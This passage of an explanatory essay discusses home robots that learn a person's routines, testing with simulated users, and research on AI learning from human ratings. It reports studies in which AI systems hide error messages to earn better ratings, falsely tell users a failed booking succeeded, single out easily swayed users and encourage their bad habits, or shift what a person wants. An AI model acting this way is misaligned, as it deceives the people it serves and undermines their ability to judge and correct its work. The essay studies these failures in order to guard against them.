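### Results with a user who reacts

Patel and Chernova therefore built a closed-loop test, in which the person reacts to what the robot does. It uses three simulated households whose routines come from patterns that real people supplied online. The robot can move objects, and the simulated person follows the recorded routine but skips any move the robot has already made correctly. If the robot does something unexpected, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) determines whether the person leaves the object there, puts it back or takes it where they need it. In a simpler version,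 the person follows a script and responds to the robot only by fetching objects from wherever it left them.

Suppose Ana normally moves ten things before breakfast. The robot correctly moves four of them for her. She moves five herself as usual and has to fetch one from a place she didn't expect. She also puts back two things that she would not otherwise have touched. The robot has saved her four moves and caused two, so the net saving is 20%, and it has disturbed 10% of her moves. Earlier studies combined such counts into an F1 score between 0 and 1:

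F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

Here that is 8 / (8 + 3 + 5) = 0.5.

The researchers tested two earlier programs, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, which predict a person's next moves from past routines and then make those moves. They also tested GPT-4o-mini by itself, their own program (GAP), and a program that knew the person's future moves and acted one time step ahead.

| Program | F1 on recordings | F1 with reacting user | Net moves saved | Moves disturbed |
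|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.634 | 0.216 | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | 0.677 | 0.002 | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| Language model alone | – | 0.076 | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP | – | 0.388 | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Perfect foresight | – | 0.617 | 44.4% | 8.2% |

STREAK scored better on recordings than the other older program. But with a user who reacted, it created extra work equal to more than one and a half times the person's normal total, even after the researchers had limited it to two moves per time step. Anyone choosing between the two programs by their scores on recordings would have picked the one that created far more extra work.

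GAP was the only one of the practical programs that clearly saved work, and it achieved about 40% of what perfect foresight could. Whether it is worth having depends on how annoying a disturbance is. Suppose Ana moves 60 things on an ordinary day. GAP would save her about 10.6 moves and disturb 7.0 things. If each disturbance, such as having to hunt for a misplaced bowl, adds as much effort as one move, she gains 3.6 moves a day, but if it adds as much as two, she loses 3.4. GAP therefore helps only if a disturbance adds less effort than 10.6 / 7.0, or about 1.5, moves.

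### How GAP learns a routine

GAP stands for grounding, anticipation and planning. Unlike the two older programs, it tries to work out what the person is doing, not only which object will move next. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads each day's log of moved objects, divides it into activities and names them, for example "cereal or oatmeal breakfast". It reuses old names where they fit and merges duplicates.
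2. For each activity, GAP records how this person tends to do it: which objects go where, in what order, and how long after the start.
3. During the day, GAP keeps 1,000 guesses about which activities are under way. When the person moves something, it favours the guesses that made the move likely.
4. A small neural network predicts which activity will come next, and when.
5. GAP lists moves that would help with the current activity or the next one. It marks down any that depend on an earlier step nobody has done, that come too early, or that the person has tended to reverse.

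Information about the activity makes GAP's predictions less easy to disrupt. If the robot has already fetched the milk, the activity is still breakfast and the spoon still comes next. With the reacting user, about a quarter of GAP's moves prepared for an activity that had not begun. Those moves were right 53% of the time, compared with 62% for moves that helped with the current activity.

GAP also learns from the moves that users reject. When the researchers removed these moves from its training data, the net saving in the test with the scripted user fell by 14.3 percentage points and disturbances rose by 19.1. The robot has to work in a home where it has made mistakes, so it does worse when its training data leaves them out.

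GAP's rule for how early to move objects would need to change before a robot used it on Ana's letters. The robot starts by moving objects up to 30 minutes before the person would. Each success lengthens this window by about 1.7 minutes and each failure shortens it by about 3.3, so the window tends toward a length at which about a third of the moves fail. That failure rate may be reasonable for cereal bowls, but it would be terrible for boxes of keepsakes.

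### What the simulated user leaves out

The simulated person keeps almost exactly the same goals whatever the robot does. The test therefore measures only saved effort, not other ways of helping, such as giving Ana time for an omelette. It also gives every move equal weight, so putting away a spoon counts as much as throwing out the box.

GPT-4o-mini is also instructed to minimise the person's own effort, and to put an object back only if leaving it would do harm, as with food that would spoil, or if the person has no foreseeable use for it. This matters because the test therefore leaves out sentimental reasons for putting things back, such as a mug having belonged to the person's grandmother. The results also depend on how the simulated person reacts. With the scripted user, STREAK saved a net 20.3% of moves and GAP saved 30.8%.

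There is direct evidence that GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model, is an imperfect stand-in for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of how closely behaviour, outcomes and ratings matched those of real people, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1 and the best model 76.0. Separate groups of real people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. The models were too cooperative, gave more favourable ratings, and tended to change course without objecting when the assistant made a mistake. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so replacing GPT-4o-mini with a newer one might not fix this.

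Although customer service differs from housework, the same faults would matter in a home. A real Ana might undo more of GAP's moves than the simulated person did, and she might tell the robot what was wrong, which the simulated person couldn't do. Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero with real people, though only on a building task in a game. The comparison between GAP and the older programs is good evidence that recordings are a poor test, but the 17.7% figure is much weaker evidence about what would happen in a real kitchen.

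### Ratings from people who see only part of the work

If the robot works while Ana is out, she can rate how well it did only by what she finds when she gets home.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI learns from such ratings. In its main example, an AI tries to install software and the person sees only a log. The installation fails, but the AI can run the command in a way that hides the error message. If the person tends to assume that no error message means no serious problem, the AI gets better ratings for hiding the error than for showing it.

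The paper distinguishes two ways learning from ratings can go wrong. Under *deceptive inflation*, the AI gets better ratings by making people overestimate its work. Under *overjustification*, it gives up some real value so that people stop underestimating its work. The researchers compare overjustification to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with a supervisor and spends all of it explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan next week's.

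Both could happen in the storage room. Suppose the robot has three ways to do the job:

| What the robot does | Real value to Ana | How good it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts everything carefully | 8 | 6 |
| Sorts everything, then takes an hour of her evening to explain it | 7 | 7 |
| Pushes everything unsorted into a cupboard | 3 | 9 |

A robot that learns from her ratings will use the cupboard. If there is no cupboard, it will give her the hour-long explanation. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if what the person sees depends only on what actually happened, any behaviour that gets the best ratings but is not truly the best must involve inflation, overjustification or both.

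A designer could try to correct for what Ana can't see. Researchers simulated four small cases in which ordinary learning from ratings chose the wrong action. A program that knew exactly what the person saw and believed chose the right action in three of them, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. The correction fails when two outcomes look identical to the person, because the robot can then learn only an average of the two from the ratings. And nobody can tell the robot exactly what Ana believes when she sees a clear floor. It would be easier to let her see more, for instance by keeping a photograph of everything the robot moves out of sight.

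### Ratings from people who can be swayed

A robot can also get better ratings by manipulating the person who gives them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed in a way the user couldn't see. The model learned to tell the user that the booking had gone through.

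The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model trained on the remaining data stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety training data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the total.

In therapy-style conversations, the harmful behaviour appeared even when only 2% of users were easily swayed. The model learned to recognise them and encourage their bad habits, while giving everybody else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. A robot could therefore treat a few households badly and still get a good average rating across thousands.

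The users in these experiments were simulated, and they rewarded harmful answers because the researchers had set them up to. But something similar could easily happen at home. Suppose Ana agrees to almost anything after ten at night because she wants to go to bed. A robot that learns from her approval would learn to ask her after ten, without any plan to deceive her.

Some evidence from real use is consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with the AI model Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for example by leaving them with false beliefs, got a higher share of positive ratings than conversations in general. This doesn't show that the harmful parts caused the approval, because the ratings covered whole conversations and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a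 better answer.

Feedback on a robot's help is more useful when the evaluator gives it after seeing the outcome. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and couldn't see the products' features without asking. The study compared two chatbots, one trained on ratings given straight after the conversation and the other on ratings given after the evaluator saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model gave both kinds of rating during training.

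| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Shoppers' rating once they knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots look the same on the immediate ratings and differ only once people learn whether they got what they needed. This is because a chatbot can influence what people expect from a television, but not what the television does. These were made-up purchases with a clear right answer, and people learned the outcome within minutes, whereas Ana might take months to discover that her letters are missing.

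### When the robot changes what Ana wants

A delayed review works only if Ana still wants roughly what she wanted at the start. The robot's questions can already shape her answers, and living with it for years could shape her more. If it always puts old things out of sight, she may come to care less about them, which would make the robot's job easier and raise its scores.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how an AI can get a higher total reward by changing what a person wants. Most methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI can change. In one example, an AI chooses whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates the idea, and he scores the first one −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he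 scores every later one +100. Over three rounds the total is +100, so an AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time will convert him.

Planning less far ahead is only a partial fix. An AI that considers only the next moment has no reason to change Bob for a later benefit. But it may show him clickbait, which pleases him now and makes him trust it less later. An AI that plans further ahead can take that loss of trust into account, but it also has more time to benefit from changing him.

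Which standards should we use to judge the change if Bob's own standards differ before and after it? Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and all of them have problems.

| Whose standards count | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to change people early so that they give high scores later |
| The person's at the end | Any manipulation counts as good if it leaves them satisfied |
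| The person's at the start | The AI may hold them to views they would have outgrown |
| Those they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them develop further than they would have alone, and may still influence them badly |
| The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they change | There may be almost nothing it is allowed to do |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Quick tricks such as clickbait still work, and the AI is less capable |
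| One chosen version, such as the person free of biases | Somebody has to decide which version is right |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must be at least as well off as if the AI did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

An AI that uses a person's starting standards gains nothing by changing them, but it can also hold the person to a goal that is bad for them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An AI that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

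The last answer in the table is the most cautious. Suppose the robot considers two versions of Ana, one who treasures the letters and one who has lost interest in them. Each version scores an action by comparing it with the robot doing nothing.

| Action | Ana who treasures the letters | Ana who has lost interest | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the box out | −100 | +5 | No |
| Put it on a high shelf | +2 | +4 | Yes |
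| Keep praising empty rooms | −5 | +3 | No |

The results are sensible here only because the example has just two versions of Ana. The rule covers everyone she could become, and one of them might be so attached to her things that she would mind losing an empty carton, in which case the robot could clear nothing.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every version of the person and how its actions would lead to each, so better data about Ana would not settle the question. They take some comfort in people managing to help one another acceptably without a theory of this.

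A home robot can probably manage too, if it treats small matters differently from permanent ones. Ana's present wishes are enough to decide where the kettle goes. Before doing anything irreversible, the robot could compare what she wants now with what she wrote down when it arrived. If they differ, it should show her what she wrote and let her decide. This doesn't remove the problem, because the robot may already have influenced what she wants, but she would at least see that her wishes had changed.

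The paper's opening example is harder. Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can easily remind her of the earlier request, but whether it should place the order if she insists depends on how binding she meant that request to be. It should ask her that when she first makes the request.

### A test plan for Ana's robot

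The first test does not require the robot to act. Ana sorts forty things from the storage room. The robot learns from how she sorts the first twenty and records its predictions for the other twenty before she reaches them. The tester should compare the robot's score with the scores of two other methods, one that guesses what most people would do and one that runs the same program with another person's weights. If the other person's weights predict Ana's choices just as well, the robot has learned about people in general rather than about Ana.

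Mistakes about keepsakes need a separate count, because a good average can hide them. Even if the robot recognises all 20 keepsakes in a test, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 2%, it would have to get 149 right in a row. Few people have that many keepsakes they would use in a test, so success can justify letting the robot sort things but not destroy them.

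Next, the robot can start to act, but only in ways that Ana can reverse. It puts anything it would have thrown out in the cellar, with a photograph and a label. For two months, it alternates between weeks of taking the initiative and weeks of doing only what she asks, since nobody can observe the same day under both conditions. The comparison won't be perfect, because habits from one week carry over into the next.

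During this time, the robot logs every action that Ana undoes, how long she took to undo it, and her reason if she gives one. It should keep these cases in its training data, as GAP does. The log will miss whatever she didn't notice or didn't bother to fix, so each week the robot should also show her ten actions she left alone and ask whether she would have preferred something else. A program should pick these actions at random so that the robot can't select its best work.

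The delayed review comes three months after the robot starts to act, before anything leaves the cellar. Ana's sister, or anyone else who isn't the robot, asks Ana the questions agreed on at the start. Ana looks through the photographs, hears what went wrong, and rates the work again. She also rereads what she wrote about her priorities on the first day. Because the questions and date are fixed, the robot can't choose a moment when she is tired or wording that favors it.

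Some patterns in the results should worry her:

| Sign | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Predictions improve, but she undoes as much as before | The robot has learned her habits and not her priorities |
| Ratings are high on the day and low at the review | It has learned to make its work look good |
| It makes more mistakes inside cupboards than in plain sight | It has learned from ratings of what she can see |
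| She gives most of her approvals late at night | It has learned when she is least careful |
| She undoes less, but complains just as much at the review | She has given up correcting it |
| Her wishes move towards whatever is easiest for the robot | It may be changing what she wants |

Each of these could have an innocent cause. For example, Ana may want fewer things because she is planning to move. But until someone finds the cause, the robot should go back to asking before it acts. If it puts even one keepsake in the discard pile, it should lose permission to choose what to throw out, however good its averages are.
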